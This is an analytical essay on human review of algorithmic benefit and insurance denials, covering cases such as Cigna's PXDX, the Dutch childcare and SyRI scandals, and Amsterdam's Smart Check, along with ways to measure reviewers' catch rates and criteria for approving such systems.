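UnitedHealth Group denied the allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, and noted that the court had not certified a class. Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs had until December 31, 2026 to ask for certification, and the case was to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. Those dates may have changed, because on September 1 the court extended one deadline by a month and asked both sides to propose changes to others (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). The court has not yet decided whether the company used the algorithm in place of physicians.

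An inspector of a public agency should ask for the records in dispute first. A reviewer's appraisal should not include how often she agrees with the system or how many denials she issues.

### Access to the file

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials manually reviewed the applications that a risk model scored as most likely to contain errors. The tax authority, which pays the benefit, began using the model in 2013. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials got no information about why the model had given an application a high score. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

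An official who receives a flag without a reason cannot check the reasoning behind it. She can only search the whole file for something wrong, and many honest files contain a missing signature or an unexplained payment. In the Netherlands, such faults could be ruinous because the authority often reclaimed the entire benefit over a small shortfall. Some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The scandal led the Dutch government to resign in January 2021. The model was only one cause of the scandal, along with the harsh repayment rule and fraud investigations that treated whole groups of parents as suspects.

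An official could have objected to the use of nationality if the screen had listed it among the reasons for a flag. But in the European Commission's experiment, seeing a discriminatory factor was not enough to make reviewers disregard it, so an agency also has to tell its reviewers which factors to disregard.

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend giving staff the raw material the claimant submitted as well as the system's reading of it. They would place the system's output among the other facts of the case so that staff do not give it undue weight. They also want staff to see which factors the system used, how heavily it weighted them, and how confident it was. The raw material probably matters most, since a confidence score would not show Denise's reviewer the misread figure.

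### Enough time to read it

Cigna, a private health insurer, used a system called PXDX that checked the diagnosis on each claim against a list of those the company accepted as grounds for covering a given test or treatment. If the diagnosis was not on the list, the claim went to a company doctor for denial. According to internal records reviewed by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50 denials, and former employees said the doctors did not see patient records.

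Cigna called it "incorrect" to say that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews deny nobody care because they happen after treatment. Patients can still be left with the bill. A lawsuit over the system is pending. The *Joint Stipulation* (2026), which the two sides filed in August, gives a trial date of November 30, 2027 under the schedule then in force.

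Cigna had a financial reason to keep the reviews short. Former executives told ProPublica that processing an ordinary medical denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so small claims were cheaper to pay than to deny. In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial, which is less than a proper review would have cost.

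A benefits office has a weaker excuse. At $40 an hour, a 12-minute review costs $8, a small fraction of a month's food aid. The total is still large enough to tempt a manager. The number of reviewers an office needs is

reviewers = denials × minutes per case ÷ (60 × hours each reviewer has for casework)

Reviewing 10,000 denials a month at 12 minutes each takes 2,000 hours. If each reviewer has 125 hours a month after leave, meetings and training, the office needs 16 reviewers. At one minute each, the reviews take about 167 hours, and the office needs little more than one reviewer. At the pace reported for Cigna, one person could finish the month's denials in three hours and 20 minutes.

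Outsiders can use the same calculation in reverse to estimate the time available for each review. If an agency tells a legislator that a person reviews all 10,000 denials, and its budget shows one full-time reviewer, that reviewer has an average of 45 seconds per case.

If reviews take 12 minutes on average, the office should not limit each one to 12 minutes. Suppose 80 percent of cases take five minutes and the rest take 40 because the reviewer has to phone an employer or a food pantry. The average is 12 minutes, but a 12-minute limit would cut short the cases in which the reviewer could learn information the software doesn't have. The office should time experienced staff on real files before it sets a workload, and time them again when the rules change.

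Workloads also rise suddenly. If denials increase to 13,000 a month and the office still has 16 reviewers, the time per case falls to about nine minutes. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban suggest that agencies consider presuming a claim valid when they cannot review it in time. This works well for someone who already receives a benefit, since the office can delay the cut. It is riskier for new applicants, who might have to repay the money later, so the office should tell them the approval is provisional.

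Rewarding reviewers for speed can lead them to rush even when they are given ample time. Formulary Watch reported that Debbie Day, a former Cigna medical director, alleges the company used review speed in deciding raises and bonuses. Cigna said it did not use review-speed scores to track individual doctors.

### Training and recorded reasons

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want agencies to tell staff about known bugs and common failures, and to show them real cases in which the system was wrong. They admit that nobody yet knows what training works best. Specific warnings are likely to work better than general ones, because the reviewer then knows where to look. A useful warning for Denise's reviewer would be: "The document reader often mistakes a handwritten 2 for a 1. Check the hours on every handwritten timesheet."

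The agency has to update the list of faults as it finds and fixes them, but the list should not become a substitute for repairs. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban say that if a formula regularly gives people with cerebral palsy too little care, staff with more authority should correct the formula instead of leaving frontline workers to adjust cases one by one.

One guide asks agencies to track when and how staff change a system's output. Agencies should also have reviewers record why they agree with an output, so that disagreeing takes no more work than agreeing. These records also have legal value, because Britain's Information Commissioner's Office has warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely accept a system's output and cannot show that they genuinely assessed it.

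It is better to ask reviewers for a fact they can find only by opening the file than for their "reason for agreeing", which will soon become a stock phrase such as "documents reviewed". Before showing the result, the screen could display the timesheet with the question "How many volunteer hours does this show?" Denise's reviewer would type 25, and the software would alert her that it had used 15. If each answer takes 20 seconds, the question would add about 56 hours a month for 10,000 denials, less than half of one reviewer's time. Reviewers could then catch a misread document without deciding the whole case twice. The question would not catch a wrongly coded rule, so reviewers also need a way to report a result that looks odd for reasons the form does not ask about.

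### What each measure misses

An agency can meet all these conditions and still have reviewers who miss most errors, so it has to measure their work as well.

**Override rate.** Good and bad reviewers can change the same share of denials, so the rate at any one time is weak evidence of how well they review. A sudden change is more informative. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend that senior staff investigate when the rate drops. If it falls from 8 to 3 percent in a month, a software update may have fixed the document reader, or a manager may have raised the daily quota from 30 cases to 60. Setting a target for the rate would make it useless as a warning, because reviewers would change just enough decisions to meet the target.

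**Time per case.** A very short review time is strong evidence that nobody read the file, but a long one proves little, since the reviewer may have left the case open over lunch. An average can hide the very short reviews. If half the cases take ten seconds and the other half take 24 minutes, the average is about 12 minutes. The agency should check what share of cases reviewers close in under a minute, and whether they opened the document that decided the case.

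Reversal rates are easy to misread, as the lawsuit against UnitedHealth shows. Articles and social media posts often refer to nH Predict's "90 percent error rate". *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) traces the number to the complaint, which alleges that about 90 percent of challenged denials were reversed but that only about 0.2 percent of patients ever appealed. Even Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, points out that the rate covers only challenged denials. If both figures are right, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from about 0.2 percent to nearly 100 percent. An agency can learn more from individual appeals by checking, for each reversal, what the first reviewer saw and why she missed the error.

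**Blind re-review.** To learn about people who never appeal, the agency can have experienced staff decide a random sample of unchallenged denials again from the original documents. These staff should not see the system's output or the first decision. The agency also has to mix in some approved claims, or the staff will know that every case they review was denied.

The results can also give an estimate of the catch rate. Suppose reviewers look at 10,000 proposed denials and overturn 780, and a check of the overturned cases shows that they were right to change 320. Experienced staff then re-review 400 of the 9,220 denials that went out and find 21 wrong, or about 5.2 percent, which suggests that about 480 of the 9,220 were wrong. The catch rate is then 320 ÷ (320 + 480), or 40 percent. Because the sample is small, the 5.2 percent estimate has a margin of error of about 2.2 percentage points,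 so the true catch rate could be from about 32 to 53 percent, even if the figure of 320 is exact.

Re-review also fails to catch errors caused by information missing from the file. If Denise had never sent the timesheet because the notice did not ask for it, a second reader would confirm the denial. The agency should therefore include cases closed over missing paperwork in the sample and phone some of the claimants.

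**Planted test cases.** The agency can slip denials that it knows to be wrong into the reviewers' normal work and count how many they catch. The number it needs is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

where *p* is the expected catch rate, *d* is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95 percent confidence. The margin is widest when *p* is one half, so that is the safe assumption. For a margin of 10 percentage points, the formula gives 96 cases. If reviewers catch 40 of them, the catch rate is about 42 percent, and the true figure is probably between 32 and 52 percent. A margin of five points would take about 384 cases.

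Ninety-six cases among 16 reviewers is six each, which is far too few to rank them. A manager who disciplined a reviewer for catching only one of six would mostly be punishing bad luck. The test measures the combined effect of screen, workload and training, and the agency should use it to judge that whole arrangement rather than individual reviewers.

Planted cases can make reviewers look better than they are. Staff may recognise an invented name or a pay stub that is too tidy, and the tester may choose errors that are easy to see. Real denials that the agency later reversed, with the names and dates changed, make better tests, but they include only the kinds of error that somebody has already found. The agency should also plant correct denials, since a reviewer who overturned everything would catch every wrong one. Staff should know that tests take place, but not which cases are tests. The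 software must stop planted cases from triggering letters or payments to real people.

Blind re-review and planted cases give the best evidence. Re-review can uncover faults nobody knew about, while planted cases measure the catch rate more precisely for the same number of files. At 12 minutes per file, 96 planted cases take about 19 hours of reviewers' time, and re-reviewing 400 denials takes 80 hours, or more if staff have to phone people.

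### Two error rates in food aid

SNAP measures errors in two ways, but only the payment error rate will determine how much of the benefits a state has to pay for. This rate is the share of benefit money that a state pays above or below the correct amount. It leaves out households that the state wrongly turns away, because they receive nothing. Wrongful denials, suspensions and terminations count in the case and procedural error rate, which also covers whether the notice was proper.

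The federal government has always paid the full cost of SNAP benefits. From October 2027, a state's share will depend on its payment error rate, as ABC News' *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (2026) explains:

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | None |
| 6% to 8% | 5% |
| 8% to 10% | 10% |
| Over 10% | 15% |

For the first year, states can use their rate from fiscal year 2025 or 2026. The national rate for 2025 was 10.62 percent, and Blake cites an estimate that 35 states could have to pay. Missouri, at 8.7 percent, would owe about $150 million a year on $1.5 billion of benefits. If it lowered its rate to just below 8 percent, it would owe half as much. States with a 2025 rate of at least 13.34 percent get a delay until at least fiscal year 2029, so Alaska, whose rate of over 23 percent is the highest in the country,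 will pay nothing at first.

A state can lower its payment error rate by calculating benefits more accurately or by turning away people whose benefits are hard to calculate. Suppose an office pays out $1 million a month and $85,000 of it is wrong, a rate of 8.5 percent. Households whose wages change from week to week receive $150,000, including $40,000 in overpayments. If the office demands so much paperwork that all of these households lose their benefits, it pays out $850,000, of which $45,000 is wrong. Its error rate falls to 5.3 percent, but the households lose $110,000 a month that they were entitled to. If the whole state did the same, its share of benefit costs would drop from 10 percent to nothing.

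The separate measure might not expose this. A denial for missing paperwork can count as correct even though the household qualified, if the office asked for each document properly and gave people enough time.

Managers can pass the incentive on to individual reviewers through the targets they set. Careful review has also cost states more since October 2026, when their share of SNAP's administrative costs rose from 50 to 75 percent. For $80,000 of review time a month, a state now pays $60,000 instead of $40,000.

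An agency can counter this by using blind re-review to calculate its own combined rate, which counts a dollar wrongly refused the same as a dollar wrongly paid. If the office in the example had wrongly refused nobody before the change, its combined rate would start at the same 8.5 percent. After the change, the office would have made $45,000 in wrong payments and $110,000 in wrong refusals, out of $960,000 that it either paid or should have paid. Its combined rate would rise to about 16 percent, while the official rate fell to 5.3 percent.

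## Deciding whether to use the system at all

An agency whose reviewers miss half of a system's wrong denials can retrain the reviewers, give them more time, or stop using the system. Laws that require human review rarely mention stopping. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that these laws make agencies less likely to stop, because having a reviewer makes a bad system look safe.

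### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals on human oversight of government algorithms, and sorted them by what they ask for.

| What the policy asks for | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on decisions made "solely" by machine | 20 | A token signature avoids the limits, and a person already makes the final decision in most high-stakes uses |
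| Human discretion to depart from the output | 14 | People often depart from it in the wrong cases |
| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | No policy defines the term, and its usual ingredients do not reliably improve decisions |

Ten of the documents concern risk scores in American criminal courts or Allegheny County's child welfare model, so the sample is not representative. But the categories cover the main rules a benefits agency will meet. The GDPR belongs in the first category, Canada's directive in the second, and European regulators' guidance on the GDPR in the third.

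Green first claims that people cannot do what these policies require. London police judged a face recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges regularly overrode risk scores, but often to detain people whose scores favoured release, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Green also sees a contradiction in buying a system because it predicts better than an agency's staff, then asking the same staff to recognise when it is wrong.

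Green's second claim is that ineffective oversight still protects the system and the people who chose it. If an agency distrusts a system so much that it expects frequent overrides, he says, it should improve the system or drop it. Human oversight instead lets managers praise the technology when it works and blame an employee when it fails. Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false face match, and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had said that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. In Denise's case, the obvious person to blame would be the caseworker who confirmed the denial after eight seconds, although the caseworker did not choose the document reader or design the screen that showed only "not met".

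The first claim is now too strong. Allegheny staff overrode many mistaken flags, as Green acknowledges, and physicians in Medicare's WISeR pilot approved many requests that had failed the initial check. The second claim does not depend on reviewers being ineffective. Robodebt's method would have been unlawful even if clerks had checked its arithmetic carefully.

### What Green would require before approval

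Green would still allow algorithms and human reviewers, but he wants an agency to justify each high-stakes system in a written report before using it. He would prohibit some uses however accurate the system is. For the rest, he wants the agency to ask how much discretion the decision needs and whether rigorous, open tests have shown that the system can be trusted.

| | Little discretion needed | Much discretion needed |
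|---|---|---|
| **Tests have not shown the system to be trustworthy** | People decide, with help from the system only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **Tests have shown it to be trustworthy** | The system decides most or all cases | People decide, with help from the system only where research shows a benefit |

An agency should approve a system task by task, because some tasks require more discretion than others. Under Medicaid's work requirement, adding up Denise's hours requires no discretion, so a tested rules engine can do it. Reading her handwriting requires little, but people should do it if the state has never measured how often its model misreads handwriting. Deciding whether an illness makes someone medically frail requires a lot of discretion, and an untested model should have no part in it.

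If people will work with the system, Green wants the agency to test the two together. It would start with cheap experiments on members of the public, then run experiments on staff, and keep monitoring after launch. The agency should assume that human oversight doesn't work until it has evidence to the contrary.

The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the city council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. State and federal agencies could use public notice and comment, a procedure that Arkansas probably didn't follow properly with its home care algorithm.

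### People deciding alone

While the evidence is missing, Green would usually let people decide. Martin and colleagues reply that this default already harms claimants. They cite the high share of faulty SNAP denials, but that figure includes both bad decisions and bad paperwork, so an agency cannot compare it directly with a system's error rate. They also cite a federal study that found widespread delays and racial disparities in pandemic unemployment benefits. They write that tens of thousands of veterans died while waiting for approval of their applications for care, but that number does not show how many would have lived with a faster decision.

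Safeguards can add to the delay. Martin and colleagues argue that if claimants could opt out of even a simple check for blank answers, an agency would have to run two systems, and everyone might wait longer.

An agency can compare the harm from delay with the harm from wrong denials. Suppose a system lets an office decide claims ten days sooner, which saves its 7,000 eligible claimants 70,000 days of waiting. Suppose it also wrongly denies 300 more people, who each go without the benefit for 180 days, or 54,000 days in total. The system reduces the total time without benefits by 16,000 days, but this figure understates the harm from wrong denials, because people who wait often get back payments, while most of the 300 will never appeal. If the office used the system only to approve clear cases, it could still avoid much of the delay without the additional wrong denials.

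The two sides partly agree. Green would apply his process only to high-stakes uses, and Martin and colleagues accept public consultation for fully automatic decisions but not for a tool that finds documents. They disagree about which process to trust when nobody has good evidence. For denials, Green's caution seems right because one faulty rule can deny benefits to many people. For approvals and paperwork, the known harm from delay is a good reason to start testing soon.

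### Accountability and dignity

Human review may be worth having even if it adds little accuracy. Green accepts that decisions involving ethical judgement and individual circumstances need a person, though he doubts that there should be a general right to a human decision. He also cites research in which people found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm.

These reasons support providing a reviewer who listens to the claimant and can answer for the result, but not a caseworker who just clicks "confirm", since Denise would never know that this person existed. A conversation with an official might be worth providing even if it rarely changed the outcome, but the agency would then need another way to control errors, because a courteous explanation does little for someone who wrongly loses health cover. The managers who bought the system and set the reviewers' workload also have to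 be accountable.

### SyRI, a system nobody outside could check

In February 2020 a Dutch court struck down the legislation behind SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), which combined government records to find possible benefit, tax and labour law fraud. The law allowed SyRI to use 17 categories of personal data. The system gave points for each risk indicator and reported people whose total passed a threshold. The law did not require the government to tell people they had been reported.

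The state said that SyRI was a simple decision tree, but it kept the indicators and the risk model secret so that people could not adapt their behaviour. The Hague District Court (2020) therefore could not verify this description or judge whether the safeguards against discrimination were adequate. This was a serious gap because the government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. Staff checked the results for false positives, but the court found this insufficient, partly because the way they made the final selection was also secret.

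The court ruled that the SyRI law violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, because the law was not transparent or verifiable enough to justify the intrusion. The law also allowed the government to combine a great deal of data without an independent review beforehand. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a good enough reason to interfere with privacy, and said that risk profiles are not unlawful in themselves. It did not find that SyRI had discriminated or accused the wrong people.

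The court left some room for secrecy by saying other legal safeguards might compensate for a lack of insight into the model. Independent inspection of a confidential model could perhaps be one of them. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the organisations that sued. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) cites a UN expert's view that the ruling was one of the first by any court to stop a digital welfare system on human rights grounds.

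### Smart Check, a system that failed its own tests

Amsterdam was far more open about Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city gave journalists several versions of the model and ran tests on its own data for them. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes a project that followed nearly all the usual advice on responsible AI.

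Investigators in Amsterdam can demand bank records and visit people's homes, yet more than half of their investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find real problems in a higher share of them. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

The system used an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model whose predictions people can interpret. It learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 factors, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. According to Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official entry for the system, after the model flagged a case, one employee checked whether it deserved an investigation, another investigated, and a third made the decision. The city also trained staff to resist automation bias.

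#### Bias that changed direction

Amsterdam mainly judged fairness by the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and the Pulitzer Center's article give the results at each stage.

| Who or what selected the cases | Groups with more wrong flags |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
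| First model | Men and people without Dutch nationality |
| Model after correction, in the city's tests | Nearly equal by nationality; men still at a disadvantage |
| Corrected model, in the live pilot | Women and Dutch nationals |

Amsterdam's first model wrongly flagged 17.7 percent of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 percent of Dutch ones. To correct this, the city changed how much weight different past cases had in training. But by another measure, the first model was biased against Dutch applicants. When it flagged a Dutch applicant, it was wrong 40 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for a non-Dutch applicant. Reducing one gap can widen the other, so an agency has to choose a measure and defend the choice. Amsterdam chose to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly between the two groups.

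#### The pilot

The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model in 2023. It flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, instead of fewer, and was no better at identifying which applications deserved it. It also wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men.

The training data probably caused some of the needless flags. More than half of its past cases deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. Suppose a model catches 70 percent of problem applications and wrongly flags 25 percent of the others. If half of 1,000 applications have problems, it makes 350 correct flags and 125 wrong ones, so 74 percent of its flags are correct. If only 7 percent have problems, it makes 49 correct flags and about 233 wrong ones, so only 17 percent are correct. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags,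 as Lighthouse Reports notes, but the change in the direction of the bias is harder to explain.

Chance may also have played a part. If the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of 800 men and 12.2 percent of 800 women, the gap would be 2.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.1 points. At higher rates of wrong flags, the same 22 percent relative difference would be stronger evidence of bias.

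Accounts of the pilot's design conflict. The Pulitzer Center's article says that a person reviewed the same applications as the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two directly.

#### The decision to stop

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said it would have been very hard to justify a system with so much bias. The project's manager wanted about 12 more months of testing, but conceded the city could not be certain the model did not discriminate. The city estimated it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with Deloitte.

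Stopping was right even if the gap between men and women was partly due to chance, because the model had failed at its main task. The human steps after each flag could not make up for that failure, because investigators could clear an applicant only after she had faced scrutiny.

The approval process had been the project's weak point. In March 2022, a 15-member council of benefit recipients and advocates had called for an end to the experiment, arguing that it was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The elected city council learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin. Green's proposal would have required the city to get approval first.

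Amsterdam then went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased. By June 2025 it had repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias. An agency that drops a system for unfairness should apply the same test to the process that replaces it.

In May 2026 a Dutch state commission called for an end to the government's current data-driven profiling. Sennay Ghebreab, who co-chaired the work, says in the University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026) that random checks are at least as effective. That cannot be true of every model. In the example above, 100 random checks would find about seven problem applications, while 100 checks of flagged ones would find 17. But random checks spread the burden evenly, and there is no good argument for using a model that doesn't clearly beat them.

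### Questions for approval

The eight questions below start with the cheapest to answer. An agency can settle the first four using mostly documents and staff time, before it builds or buys anything. Robodebt would have failed the second question and SyRI would have failed the fourth, while Smart Check did fail the fifth.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Result that should stop deployment |
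|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the agency need the system? | Current error rates and waiting times; a trial of a simpler remedy, such as a clearer form or random checks | The agency has not measured its current process, or the simpler remedy works as well |
| 2. Does the law allow this use? | The agency's legal authority, and a programme rule behind every reason for denial | A score or an estimate would take the place of a legal ground |
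| 3. How much judgement does the decision need? | Experienced staff decide the same 200 files separately and explain any differences | The system would deny claims in which the rule calls for individual judgement |
| 4. Can outsiders check it? | An independent tester and a claimant's lawyer try to obtain the rules, factors and records they need | The agency or the vendor withholds them without an adequate independent check |
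| 5. Does it make fewer mistakes than the current process? | Staff and the system assess the same random sample of new applications, with no effect on claimants; experts then judge both, with results for each group | It does no better than staff, or it makes more mistakes about one group and the agency cannot correct this |
| 6. Do reviewers catch its mistakes? | Wrong denials planted in a normal workload; a comparison of staff with and without the system | Reviewers miss the agreed catch rate, or staff decide worse with the system |
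| 7. Can claimants correct a mistake in time? | Claimants look for planted errors in sample notices; staff run a test appeal from start to finish | Most claimants cannot find the error, or the software cuts benefits during a timely appeal |
| 8. Who approves the system, and who can switch it off? | A public report on the first seven answers; a vote or public comments; a rehearsal of working without the system | Nobody outside the agency has approved it, or the office cannot work without it |

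The agency should set its pass marks before it sees any results, because a team that has spent years on a system will usually want more time to fix it. Exceptions should need the same outside approval as the system itself. Under M-25-21, by contrast, an agency's own chief AI officer can waive the safeguards.

A model that fails one of the questions may still be usable for part of the work. Suppose a state tests the model that misread Denise's timesheet. On 400 typed pay stubs, the model makes 4 mistakes and staff make 16. On 400 handwritten timesheets, the model makes 36 and staff make 8. If the model passes the other questions, the state can use it for typed pay stubs and have staff read the handwritten timesheets.
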